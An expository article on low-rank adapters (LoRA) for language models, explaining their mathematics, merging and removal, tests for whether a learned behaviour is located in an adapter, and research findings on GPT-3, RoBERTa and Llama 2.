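# Low-rank adapters and where fine-tuned language models store what they learn

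## How a low-rank adapter works, and what it means to locate a behaviour in one

A low-rank adapter is a small set of weights that engineers add to a language model and train to change its behaviour, leaving the model's own weights unchanged. The technique is called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, and Hu, Shen and colleagues at Microsoft introduced it in *LoRA* (2021). Dozens of variants have followed. In *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, He, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran more than 3,000 experiments on twenty of them and found that plain LoRA, with well-chosen settings, matches or beats most of them.

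Training an adapter produces a file, often of only a few megabytes, that normally holds everything the training changed. It is sometimes roughly right to say that the learned behaviour is in the file, and that whoever has the file can turn the behaviour up, down or off. But "in the file" can mean several things, and the meaning that is easiest to demonstrate is the least informative.

### Weights, activations and the frozen base model

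A language model converts text into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. The list at a given layer for a given piece of text is called an activation. The model also stores numbers called weights in matrices (rectangular tables), and these stay fixed once training ends, whereas activations change with the input. At most steps, the model multiplies an activation $x$ by a weight matrix $W$ to get a new list $Wx$, in which each entry is a weighted sum of the entries of $x$. Between these multiplications, it applies non-linear operations, such as setting negative numbers to zero. Most current language models are transformers, whose layers contain two kinds of block. Attention blocks carry information from one word's position to another's, and feed-forward blocks, also called MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), process each position separately.

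Pretraining sets the weights by having the model predict enormous amounts of text. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. At each step, a program measures the model's error on a few examples, computes which way to change each weight to reduce that error, and changes the weights slightly. These computed directions make up the gradient. Full fine-tuning can change every weight and produces a second model as large as the first. With an adapter, the program keeps the original weights fixed, or "frozen", and changes only the added ones. The model made up of the frozen weights is called the base model.

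### The update and its size

For a frozen matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, Hu and colleagues use in its place

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and only $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $r$ is a small number that the engineer picks. The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the update. Dividing by $r$ reduces the need to retune the other settings whenever $r$ changes.

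A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million entries. Wang and Veitch (2025) adapted matrices of this size in Alpaca-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* An adapter with $r = 8$ has 8 × 4,096 entries in $A$ and as many in $B$, 65,536 in all, or one for every 256 in the original matrix. The product $BA$ is still a full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix in which every entry may differ from zero, so the adapter can alter all 16.8 million weights at once. It can alter them only in a limited set of ways, because $BA$ has rank at most 8.

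Before training, $A$ holds random numbers and $B$ holds zeros, so $BA$ is zero and the adapted model behaves exactly like the base model. If both matrices started at zero, neither would ever change, because the gradient for each contains the other as a factor. With only $B$ at zero, the first training step changes $B$, and from then on both can change.

The other main form of adapter is itself a small network. Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, inserted "bottleneck" modules into each layer of BERT, an earlier text model from Google. A module shrinks the activation to a short list, applies a non-linear function, expands the result to full length and adds it to the original activation. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, these modules scored 80.0 against 80.4 for full fine-tuning, with 3.6% as many trained parameters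 per task. He, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, then showed that LoRA has the same shrink-and-expand form as a bottleneck module, but without the non-linear function in the middle. They also described a parallel adapter, a small MLP that sits beside a block of the model, takes the same input and adds its result to the block's output. Because LoRA has no non-linear function, an engineer can fold its update into the weight matrix, whereas a bottleneck module has to run as an extra step whenever it is used.

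### Rank, subspaces and singular values

The smallest adapter has $r = 1$. Then $A$ is a single row, the read vector $a$, and $B$ is a single column, the write vector $b$. If the scale $\alpha/r$ is 1, the adapter adds $(a \cdot x)\,b$ to the output for an input $x$. The dot product $a \cdot x$ measures how much of $x$ lies along $a$, and the adapter adds that much of $b$. Suppose $a = (1,0)$ and $b = (0,2)$. For the input $(3,5)$, $a \cdot x$ is 3 × 1 + 5 × 0 = 3, so the adapter adds 3 × (0,2) = (0,6). For the input $(0,5)$, $a \cdot x$ is 0, so the adapter adds nothing.

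A rank-1 adapter always shifts the layer's output in the same direction, but the size of the shift depends on the input, and some inputs produce no shift. Training could in principle find a read vector that responds to questions about medicine but hardly at all to recipes. A single direction can therefore produce a conditional behaviour, one that appears in only some contexts.

Rank is the number of independent directions along which an update can read from its input and write to its output. With $r = 8$, there are up to eight read vectors and eight write vectors, and for any input, the change to the output is a mixture of the eight columns of $B$. These mixtures form a subspace of at most eight dimensions within the 4,096-dimensional output space, just as the mixtures of two independent directions in three-dimensional space form a plane. On the input side, a difference between two activations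 doesn't affect the adapter's output if it lies in the 4,088 or more dimensions orthogonal to the read vectors. Two rank-8 adapters on one matrix make a combined update of rank 16 or less.

This limit restricts the geometry of the update to each matrix separately. A typical adapter changes matrices in dozens of layers, with non-linear steps between them, and a change along one direction in an early layer can affect the model's answers on many subjects. A low rank therefore does not imply that the adapter has learned only one behaviour, or a simple one. Experiments are needed to find how low the rank can go before performance suffers. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two can be enough.

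It would be natural to look for separate skills in the separate columns of $B$, but the columns have no fixed meaning. For any invertible $r$ by $r$ matrix $M$, the pair $BM$ and $M^{-1}A$ has the same product as $B$ and $A$, hence gives the same model with different columns. Singular value decomposition (SVD) removes most of this arbitrariness. It rewrites the update as a sum of rank-1 pieces,

$$\Delta W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top} + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^{\top} + \dots$$

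in which the read directions $v_i$ have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, the write directions $u_i$ likewise, and the singular values $\sigma_i$ give the size of each piece, largest first. The worked example has one piece, with $v = (1,0)$, $u = (0,1)$ and $\sigma = 2$. If an engineer keeps the first few pieces and drops the rest, the result is the closest matrix of that lower rank, where "closest" refers to the sum of squared differences between entries. Whether it is also closest in behaviour is another matter, since a small piece may carry the very thing one cares about.

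An adapter's size also doesn't determine the subspace in which it acts. *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning* (2026) stresses that the number of trained parameters, the rank of the update and the subspace are three distinct design choices. Hugging Face's *LoRA*, the manual page for a widely used adapter library, describes two opposite settings. PiSSA starts the adapter along the largest singular directions of the pretrained matrix, while MiCA fixes the write directions along the smallest ones. Finding that a MiCA adapter writes only along minor directions would therefore reveal how it was configured, not what it learned.

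### Detaching, merging and scaling

An adapted model can keep its adapter separate, computing $W_0x$ and $BAx$ side by side and adding the results. Detaching the adapter then means skipping the second computation. Alternatively, an engineer can merge the adapter by calculating $W$ once and storing it in place of $W_0$. A merged model runs exactly as fast as the original, but it has no separate adapter file to delete, and its weights don't show which part of each value came from the adapter. Someone who still has $A$ and $B$ can subtract the update to recover $W_0$, up to rounding error. Hugging Face provides one command that merges the adapter and keeps a copy for later unmerging, and another that merges the adapter and discards it.

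The detached file is small because it omits the base model. Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation* describes a 350-million-parameter model whose adapter takes up 6.3 megabytes. An operator can therefore serve many customers from one base model, swapping in each customer's file on request.

The third operation is scaling, which replaces $BA$ with $\lambda BA$. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the base model and $\lambda = 1$ gives the model as trained, but $\lambda$ can also take other values, such as 0.5, 3 or −1. The change to each weight is proportional to $\lambda$, but the change in the model's behaviour may not be.

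### What deleting the adapter proves

If training changed only $A$ and $B$, deleting them returns every matrix to $W_0$. For every possible input, including those nobody has thought to test, the model then gives the same next-word probabilities as it did before fine-tuning. Such a guarantee is unusual in the field. If a developer instead trains a model further so that it stops doing something, the only way to check is to try prompts, and nobody can try them all. A detachable adapter therefore looks like a good place to put a capability that a developer may later want to remove.

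Switching the adapter off restores the base model only if nothing outside the adapter has changed, and common practice often breaks this condition. If training also updates the bias terms (constants that the model adds after a multiplication), switching the adapter off does not restore the base model's output, according to the documentation of MindNLP, another software library. Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* describes an option that fully fine-tunes chosen layers alongside the adapter. Some ways of initialising an adapter, such as PiSSA, adjust the frozen weights before the first training step, so the user has to restore those weights as well. A careful engineer can avoid these problems by keeping track of which weights have changed.

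Even when removing an adapter restores the base model exactly, this does not show where a behaviour is stored. The guarantee relies only on the fact that $W_0 + 0 = W_0$, so it holds whether the adapter has learned one skill, learned ten unrelated skills, or been filled with random numbers. It holds at rank 1 and at rank 4,096, where LoRA has roughly the same freedom as full fine-tuning. Subtracting the weight changes from a fully fine-tuned model also restores the base model, but that is not evidence that full fine-tuning stored a behaviour in a particular place.

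Deleting an adapter cannot show that one learned behaviour is separate from the others the adapter picked up. *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning* describes adapters trained on deliberately corrupted reasoning examples, where a single update had both useful and harmful effects, and deleting such an adapter removes both. Deletion also cannot show that the base model lacked the ability. Hu and colleagues remark that GPT-3 already performs tolerably on tasks with just a few examples in its prompt, and that fine-tuning improves on that. In such a case, training has at least partly elicited an ability the base model already had, and a well-written prompt may elicit it again after the adapter is deleted.

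An early experiment shows how removing modules can mislead researchers about where an ability is stored. Houlsby and colleagues removed trained modules from BERT without further training. Removing any single layer's modules lowered accuracy by at most 2%. Removing all of them reduced it to 37% on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and to 69% on CoLA, a test of grammaticality, the same scores as always giving the most common answer. These results do not establish that the whole ability was in the modules, spread thinly over the layers. The fall to 37% reflects a mismatch between components at least as much as a missing ability, because the team had also trained normalisation parameters and a classifier, the component that turns BERT's final activation into an answer. The classifier had adjusted to activations from a model with modules, and now it received activations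 from a model without them. In the same work, fine-tuning only BERT's top layer gave 77.8% on MNLI, so the lower layers of the base model evidently supplied much of what the task requires.

### Five tests

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) raises a related concern about experiments that edit one component of a model and observe how its behaviour changes. A successful edit does not show that editing that component was necessary for the change, or that it was the best component to edit. Saying that a behaviour is "located" in a component can mean several different things, and each needs its own test. For example, an adapter trained on a furniture shop's letters might make a model answer in French and recommend the shop's sofas. The behaviour to locate here is the recommendations.

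A *sufficiency* test checks whether the adapter alone produces the behaviour, in this case whether a fresh copy of the base model recommends sofas once the file is attached. If the adapter was the only thing trained, and the training worked, it will almost certainly pass. The test is more informative when applied to part of an adapter, such as one layer's matrices or the component with the largest singular value. The result also depends on the base model, since $A$ and $B$ do nothing by themselves, and the same file might not make another model recommend sofas.

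*Selective removal* tests whether deleting one component removes the target behaviour but leaves other things learned in the same training. For example, the model might lose what it learned about sofas but keep its French. If a model has only one adapter and that adapter learned several things, deleting it fails the test because it removes all of them. A model can pass only if it has at least two components and training put the target behaviour in a different one from the other things it learned.

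*Specificity* is the test of whether the component changes the target behaviour and little else. Removing the recommendations, for example, should not make the model worse at arithmetic it could already do. This is hard to establish because nobody can measure everything else the model does. *SCALPEL* (2026) trains low-rank edits that disable a chosen capability, such as translation or moral reasoning, and checks for side effects with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Edits of rank 2 removed the target most consistently over five tasks, with little rise in perplexity. That is encouraging, but perplexity is an average, so it may barely change when the model loses a narrow skill.

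A component may also look specific to one behaviour only because the experimenter tested few behaviours. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) disabled the transistors of a simulated Atari processor one at a time and checked whether each of three games still ran. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one game, such as Donkey Kong, but they belong to general-purpose circuits like adders. Testing a fourth game would probably have changed which transistors looked specific to a single game.

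*Robustness of removal* tests whether the behaviour stays away under prompting or brief retraining. For example, a tester might tell the model that it works for the shop, or fine-tune it on twenty letters, and see whether the sofas return. If the model's only adapter has been deleted, this tests only the base model. The deletion removes what training added but does not make the behaviour harder to learn, so repeating the same training will work as easily as it did the first time.

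*Uniqueness* tests whether the behaviour needs this subspace or whether another would have served as well. A researcher can check by training again with the adapter confined to other layers and seeing whether the model still recommends sofas. Often it probably would. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) tests adapters on a word-binding task in a 32-layer model. Adapters on all layers reached a score of 1.00. Adapters confined to eight layers, with their rank raised to keep the total capacity equal, reached 0.94 in early layers, 0.86 in middle layers and 0.76 in late layers. Location affected the score, but a researcher who had tried only one of these three groups could have claimed to have found where the binding is.

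Wang and Veitch tested an earlier claim that truthfulness in Alpaca-7B is located in 16 of its 1,024 attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention block). The earlier work chose those heads because simple classifiers trained on their activations were the best at telling true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed vector at those heads made the model's answers more truthful. When Wang and Veitch did the same at random heads, there was often no noticeable effect, which seemed to confirm the choice. But when they replaced the fixed vectors with rank-1 updates trained for the purpose, the chosen heads and randomly picked heads both did about as well as an update to every head. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five were each enough on their own. The method restricted only where each update could write. The read vector still took in all the heads of the layer, so an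 edit "at a single head" also used input from the others. Even so, because five different heads were each enough, none of them can be the only location of truthfulness.

Failing the uniqueness test matters more for some purposes than for others. A developer who trains a capability into one module so they can delete it later may not mind that another module would have worked equally well. But the failure does matter to an investigator trying to find where an existing model stores a behaviour, and to anyone who hopes that blocking one subspace will stop later training from rebuilding the behaviour in another.

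## GPT-3 and RoBERTa: how few directions fine-tuning needs

The low-rank idea began with experiments on small image classifiers to find out how many of a network's parameters a task needs. In *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018) restricted the number of directions in which training could change the parameters and looked for the point at which it stopped working.

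Write all the weights of a network as one long list $\theta$ with $D$ entries. Ordinary training can move this list in any of $D$ directions. Li and colleagues instead set

$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pz$$

where $\theta_0$ holds the starting weights, $P$ is a matrix of random numbers with $D$ rows and $d$ columns, and $z$ is a short list of $d$ numbers. A random number generator fills in $P$ once, and training never touches it. Only $z$ changes, starting from zero. Every weight can still move, but $d$ dials control all of them together. Li and colleagues raised $d$ until the network reached 90% of the score that ordinary training achieves, and called that value of $d$ the measured intrinsic dimension of the task.

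A random subspace can contain a good solution because many different weight settings can solve the same task. Suppose a network has two weights, both starting at zero, and the task requires only that they add up to 1. The solutions form a line, and a random line through the starting point will cross it unless the two are parallel. Training then needs to adjust only one number, the position along the random line. Li and colleagues' toy problem has 1,000 weights in ten groups, and the weights in each group must add up to a required sum. These ten conditions leave 990 directions in which the weights can move without breaking any of them. As expected, training in random subspaces first succeeded at $d = 10$.

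On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a network with 199,210 weights needed about 750 dimensions. This number depends heavily on there being a pattern to learn. When Li and colleagues assigned the digits' labels at random, a larger network needed 190,000 dimensions to memorise the 50,000 arbitrary answers. The number also depends on the 90% threshold. When they required 100% of the ordinary score, the measurement became unstable and was sometimes nearly as high as $D$.

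### Two hundred numbers for RoBERTa

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, applied the method to pretrained language models, using the pretrained weights as $\theta_0$. RoBERTa is a successor to BERT, and the largest version they used has about 355 million weights. Storing $P$ for $d = 1{,}000$ would have taken 1.42 terabytes, so they used a shortcut that computes $Pz$ from a few structured random matrices.

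On MRPC, a test of whether two sentences are paraphrases, this model needed 207 trained numbers to reach the 90% mark. Some of them set the strength of the change in each layer, and without that adjustment the model needed 322. On QQP, which tests the same thing for pairs of questions and has roughly a hundred times as many training examples, it needed 774.

The 207 numbers recover much of the benefit of fine-tuning, but not all of it. Hu and colleagues list 90.9% accuracy on MRPC, a yes-or-no task, for the same model after full fine-tuning, and nine-tenths of that is about 82%. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) also notes that such counts vary with the tolerance and the optimiser, and differ from the true intrinsic dimension. Aghajanyan and colleagues suspect that the true figure for RoBERTa is lower, but concede that nobody has proved that ordinary fine-tuning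 stays in so small a space.

Pretraining is a large part of why fine-tuning needs so few directions. When Aghajanyan and colleagues trained a smaller RoBERTa from scratch, the intrinsic dimension of tasks the model had never seen fell steadily as pretraining went on. They interpret the numbers trained in fine-tuning as a description of the task within the framework that the pretrained weights supply. On that reading, the 207 numbers, which take up less than a kilobyte, mostly refer to what RoBERTa has already learned and are useless without it.

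### The experimenter chose the subspace

These results are encouraging for anyone who wants small removable modules, because setting $z$ back to zero restores the original model exactly. But the subspace was chosen at random before training began, so it was not derived from the behaviour, which is discouraging for anyone trying to find where the behaviour is stored.

Li and colleagues repeated their MNIST runs and found that the quality of the solution depended heavily on the number of dimensions but little on the random draw of $P$. Two runs with different random seeds could therefore both succeed using almost entirely different directions. On a scale where 1 means identical, the expected overlap between two random 207-dimensional subspaces of a 355-million-dimensional space is 207 divided by 355 million, or less than one in a million.

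In the example with two weights, the task determines the sum of the weights but not how much each contributes. An engineer who lets only the first weight move will end at (1, 0) and could report that the behaviour is in that weight, while a colleague who lets only the second move will end at (0, 1) and could report that it is in the second. Both have a sufficient module, but both fail the uniqueness test.

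### Scores by rank on GPT-3

Hu and colleagues cite both of these studies as the inspiration for LoRA. Their guess was that the change to each weight matrix also has a low "intrinsic rank". But LoRA limits training in a different way. In the random-subspace method the directions are fixed and training finds the coordinates. LoRA fixes only the number of directions in each matrix, and training finds the directions themselves. A rank of 1 may sound smaller than 207 dimensions, but it is far larger. Rank-1 adapters on two matrices in each of GPT-3's 96 layers contain 4.7 million trained numbers. (Researchers have since improved a Qwen2.5 model's reasoning scores by training just thirteen.)

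Hu and colleagues used the version of GPT-3 with 175 billion weights. Each attention block has four matrices. The query and key matrices determine how much each position draws on the others, the value matrix determines what it takes from them, and the output matrix passes on the result. The percentage of correct answers on WikiSQL, which requires turning a question about a table into a database query, was as follows.

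| Matrices adapted | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 4 | Rank 8 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 68.8 | 69.6 | 70.5 | 70.4 | 70.0 |
| Query and value | 73.4 | 73.3 | 73.7 | 73.8 | 73.5 |
| All four | 74.1 | 73.7 | 74.0 | 74.0 | 73.9 |

Full fine-tuning scored 73.8. Scores vary by about 0.5 from run to run, so raising the rank from 1 to 64 gave no measurable improvement when two or four matrices were adapted. The choice of matrices mattered more, as rank 1 on the query and value matrices beat rank 64 on the query matrix alone.

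A low-rank update can change a model's behaviour a lot. On MNLI, GPT-3 scored 40.6% with six worked examples in its prompt, compared with about 33% for guessing. Rank-1 adapters on the query and value matrices raised its score to 91.3%. A bad score from one prompt doesn't prove that the ability was missing, so these figures don't show whether training taught GPT-3 the task or elicited an ability it already had. Hu and colleagues don't expect a small rank to be enough for every task. They suggest that a task in a language other than the one used in pretraining could well need a much higher rank.

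### Whether training finds the same directions twice

Because LoRA finds its own directions, one can train twice and compare. Hu and colleagues applied SVD to the matrix $A$ of each adapter, took the $i$ strongest read directions from one and the $j$ strongest from the other, and calculated

$$\phi = \frac{\lVert U_i^{\top} U'_j \rVert_F^2}{\min(i,j)}$$

The columns of $U_i$ and $U'_j$ are the chosen directions, each of length 1. The numerator sums the squared cosines of the angles between each column of $U_i$ and each column of $U'_j$. The measure is 1 if the smaller subspace lies inside the larger, and 0 if the two are perpendicular.

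The strongest direction in a rank-8 adapter overlapped with the strongest in a rank-64 adapter by more than 0.5, while the other directions overlapped much less. For a single pair of directions, 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 45 degrees. This isn't a close match, but it is far above the score of about 0.00008 expected for two random directions among GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions. Two rank-64 adapters trained from different random seeds also shared directions, more for the query matrix than for the value matrix. Hu and colleagues conclude that the strongest directions are the useful ones and that the others may be mostly noise.

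So the choice of directions isn't wholly arbitrary. Without constraints, GPT-3 and the task together lead training to some of the same directions. This is evidence that training tends towards those directions, but it doesn't show that they are the only ones that would work. Testing that would require blocking training from using the shared direction and seeing whether the score drops.

### What the update amplifies

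Hu and colleagues then asked whether the update strengthens something GPT-3 already does. They measured the size of a matrix by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For a query matrix in the middle of the model, the rank-4 update $\Delta W$ has norm 6.91. To measure how strongly the frozen matrix $W_0$ already connects the update's four read directions $V$ to its four write directions $U$, they computed the norm of $U^{\top}W_0V$.

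Projected onto the rank-4 adapter's directions, the frozen matrix had a norm of 0.32, compared with 0.02 for four random directions and 21.67 for its own strongest four. The matrix was therefore much stronger in the adapter's directions than chance would predict, but still weak compared with its strongest directions. Hu and colleagues divide the adapter's own norm, 6.91, by 0.32 to get an amplification factor of about 21.5. They infer that the adapter amplifies features that GPT-3 learned in pretraining but did not emphasise. At rank 64 the factor was only about 2, which they attribute to the many extra directions that barely needed amplifying.

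The evidence for "already present" is the comparison of 0.32 with 0.02. The factor of 21.5 is weaker evidence because it compares only sizes. It would be infinite if $W_0$ had no connection between these directions, even though there would then be nothing to amplify. The ratio also doesn't show whether the update reinforces the pattern in $U^{\top}W_0V$ or overwrites it. The finding fits elicitation, but it comes from one kind of matrix in one model. LoRA training on Llama 2 can also produce "intruder dimensions", which are strong new singular directions unlike any in the base matrix.

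### The factors and their product

Another weakness of the overlap measurements is that Hu and colleagues took the directions from $A$ alone. Because $BA = (BG)(G^{-1}A)$ for any invertible matrix $G$, the same update can come with many different versions of $A$, whose strongest directions may differ. Comparing the two GPT-3 adapters still has some value because both started in the same way, with $B$ at zero, but the ranking of directions partly reflects how training split the update between $A$ and $B$. The amplification figures avoid this problem because they use the SVD of the product $BA$.

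The same ambiguity can spoil a selective-removal test. Suppose a rank-2 adapter for the furniture shop happens to have one read-write pair for French, $(a_1, b_1)$, and another for sofas, $(a_2, b_2)$. Its update is $b_1a_1 + b_2a_2$. Deleting the second pair removes the sofas and keeps the French. Now write the same update as

$$b_1(a_1 - a_2) + (b_1 + b_2)a_2$$

Multiplying out gives the original sum, so the model behaves identically on every input. But deleting the second pair now leaves $b_1(a_1 - a_2)$, which also changes the French. An engineer who inspects the columns of $B$ one by one cannot tell which version training produced. The read subspace, the write subspace and the product are the same in both versions, so claims about where the model stores what it learned should be based on those.

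Even so, $A$ and $B$ play different roles. Zhu, Greenewald and colleagues (2024), in *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large several times and compared the resulting matrices. Adapters trained on the same task from different random starts had similar $B$ matrices, and adapters trained on different tasks had dissimilar ones. The $A$ matrices were similar if they started from the same random numbers, even when the tasks differed, and dissimilar otherwise.

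Zhu and colleagues explain why. Freezing $A$ at random values and training only $B$ limits the adapter to $r$ random measurements of the input but still lets it write in any direction. Freezing $B$ instead confines the adapter's output to $r$ random directions, which probably exclude most of what the task requires. For a single linear layer, they prove that freezing $A$ is, with high probability, at least as good as freezing $B$ when the rank is small compared with the width. When the inputs occupy only $r$ dimensions, a random $A$ loses nothing, because some $B$ compensates for it exactly.

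As an example of that last case, suppose that every training input is a multiple of (1, 1). The read vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) then give the same measurement on every training input, so no amount of such data can distinguish them. On the new input (1, 0), however, the first vector gives 1 and the second gives 0, so only an adapter with the first vector has any effect. Where a behaviour appears outside the training data then depends on the seed.

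These results are in slight tension with the finding that GPT-3 adapters trained from different seeds shared read directions. Both can be true if training adds a few strong directions to an $A$ that otherwise stays near its random start, but the two teams studied different models and used different measures.

### How much an adapter can change

How much an adapter can change a model depends on the adapter's rank. In *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, Zeng and Lee (2023) proved that, under mild conditions, adapters whose rank is half the embedding size (the length of the activations that pass between layers) can turn one transformer into any other of the same size. Similar results hold for frozen models with random weights, which have no skills for an adapter to elicit.

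Deeper frozen models need lower-rank adapters, as Zeng and Lee's simplest case shows. In a network without non-linear steps, the layers multiply together into a single matrix. Changing each of $L$ matrices by an update of rank $R$ can change the product by an update of rank up to $RL$. Since 32 × 128 = 4,096, adapters of rank 128 are enough for a network with 32 layers of width 4,096 to match practically any linear target. For ordinary fully connected networks, Zeng and Lee's threshold for the adapter rank is the width multiplied by the target's depth and divided by the frozen model's depth.

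The theorem establishes that suitable adapters exist, not that training would find them. Its rank threshold for transformers is also far above the ranks commonly used. For GPT-3 the threshold would be 6,144, half the width of a square weight matrix, and at that rank $A$ and $B$ together have as many entries as the matrix itself. A rank-8 adapter is far more constrained. Still, adapters aren't inherently limited to narrow changes, since at a high enough rank the detachable file can hold the entire difference between two unrelated models.

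### One place for many tasks

An adapter's location can also be the same for different tasks. In *Rethinking Adapter Placement*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) estimated how strong a gradient each possible adapter would receive at the start of training. In each model, one feed-forward matrix in an early layer stood out with the strongest gradient (layer 6 in Qwen3-8B and layer 1 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct). This matrix was the same for all four training sets, which included mathematics and programming.

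A single adapter there, with 0.7% of the usual number of trained parameters, averaged 64.2 on Llama's mathematics, programming and conversation tests, against 62.6 for adapters throughout the model. The gap was wider in general instruction tuning, 61.8 against 58.2, but mostly because adapters throughout the model lowered its score from the 61.0 it had before tuning. Placement mattered, since adapters on matrices with weaker gradients scored lower. But if the best site for mathematics is also the best site for programming, an adapter's location is little evidence of what it has learned.

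In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 1,200 models, including 500 LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B. They report that models of the same architecture trained on different tasks share a low-dimensional subspace in each layer. To find it, they line up the models' corresponding weights, subtract the average, and use SVD to find the few directions that account for most of the remaining variation. If they are right, adapters for different tasks differ mainly in their coordinates within a common subspace. That would be compatible with Hu and colleagues' expectation that each task amplifies its own directions, because those directions could all lie within the larger shared subspace.

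Directions that account for most of the variation in the weights may not account for the models' behaviour. Subtracting the average removes whatever all the models have in common, so the subspace describes how they differ from that average, and rebuilding a model means adding the average back. Kaushik and colleagues' theorem concerns how accurately one could estimate a shared subspace, and they state that it doesn't imply that a low-rank one exists, so the evidence for one comes from their experiments. They report that the pattern holds whatever the initialisation, but given Zhu and colleagues' finding about $A$, it would be worth checking for each collection of adapters how much of the shared read subspace comes from shared starting values.

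Even if the adapters do share a subspace, it would fail the uniqueness test if random ones work nearly as well, as they did for RoBERTa. Training may tend towards certain directions even if they aren't necessary. A shared subspace would also be a problem for a developer hoping to remove one behaviour by blocking the subspace it uses, since blocking it would interfere with the other 499 adapters too.

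## Llama 2: the same test score from two kinds of weight change

Full fine-tuning and a low-rank adapter can bring a model to the same test score. Several of the closest comparisons between them use Llama 2, a family of models whose weights Meta released in 2023. These comparisons suggest that the two methods change the weights differently, so an adapter is not just a compact copy of what full fine-tuning would have learned. They also suggest that some of the most prominent directions an adapter adds damage the model's older abilities more than they support the new skill.

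### Learning and forgetting

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, trained the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 separately on programming and mathematics, each in two ways. Continued pretraining used up to 20 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) of raw code or mathematical web pages. Instruction tuning used questions with answers, 73 million tokens for code and 103 million for mathematics. They measured learning with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The best scores, as fractions of problems solved, were as follows.

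| Training | Test | Best adapter | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | HumanEval | 0.224 | 0.263 |
| Code, instruction tuning | HumanEval | 0.498 | 0.497 |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining | GSM8K | 0.203 | 0.293 |
| Mathematics, instruction tuning | GSM8K | 0.634 | 0.642 |

The best adapter had rank 256 in every row. Adapters with the more usual ranks of 16 and 64 scored only 0.358 and 0.417 after four passes through the code instructions.

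To measure forgetting, Biderman and colleagues averaged the model's scores on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science. After training on 20 billion tokens of code, the fully fine-tuned model averaged 0.545 and the rank-256 adapter 0.617. After continued pretraining on mathematics, the two averages were almost the same (0.613 and 0.616).

A model that changes less will forget less, so it is fairer to compare models that have learned equally well. In instruction tuning on code, the rank-256 adapter matched full fine-tuning and forgot less, but in mathematics full fine-tuning gave slightly more learning for the same amount of forgetting. Models with equal scores could also behave differently. When the code models wrote 50 solutions to each problem, full fine-tuning produced fewer distinct solutions than the base model, and LoRA fell in between.

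### When an adapter keeps up

*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, gives two conditions under which LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning. The first is that the adapter covers all the layers, especially the MLPs. On Llama-3.1-8B, rank-128 adapters on the MLPs beat rank-256 adapters on the attention blocks, with about the same number of trained parameters. The second is that the adapter has enough capacity for the data. Smaller adapters followed the same learning curve as full fine-tuning at first but then fell behind, and those with lower ranks fell behind sooner.

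A rough count of bits shows how the second condition applies to the Llama 2 results. Thinking Machines estimates that memorising a dataset takes at most about one bit per token, and cites earlier work in which networks stored about two bits per parameter. A rank-256 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B, which is close to Llama 2 in size, has 0.70 billion parameters and so could hold about 1.4 billion bits. That is far too few for 20 billion tokens of code but ample for 73 million tokens of instructions, which fits the code results in the table. However, the count doesn't explain why Llama 2 scored only 0.358 with a rank-16 adapter, which would have room for about 88 million bits and should also be able to hold the instructions.

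Reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and learns from a score for each one, needs much less capacity. If each score provides about one bit of information, 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each provide at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B has about three million parameters, and Thinking Machines found that rank 1 was enough to match full fine-tuning.

The comparison also depends on learning rate and batch size. LoRA's best learning rate (the size of each training step) was about ten times that of full fine-tuning, so using the same rate for both would put one of them at a disadvantage. With large batches, where each step averages over many examples, LoRA fell behind in some experiments whatever its rank. According to Thinking Machines, this is probably because training a product of two matrices proceeds differently from training one matrix directly.

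### Intruder dimensions

In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) looked for differences in the weights themselves. They used the Llama 2 models that Biderman and colleagues had trained, and they fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a smaller version of RoBERTa, on six classification tasks. LoRA and full fine-tuning gave similar scores on most of these tasks. On MNLI, for example, RoBERTa reached 86.8% with rank-1 adapters, 87.2% with rank-64 adapters and 87.5% with full fine-tuning.

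Shuttleworth and colleagues applied SVD to each weight matrix before and after training. The second decomposition uses the whole tuned matrix, $W_0 + \Delta W$, so it shows how the update combines with the original weights. After full fine-tuning, the strongest singular vectors matched the original ones almost one for one. After LoRA, some of the strongest had no counterpart in the original matrix. The researchers call these *intruder dimensions*.

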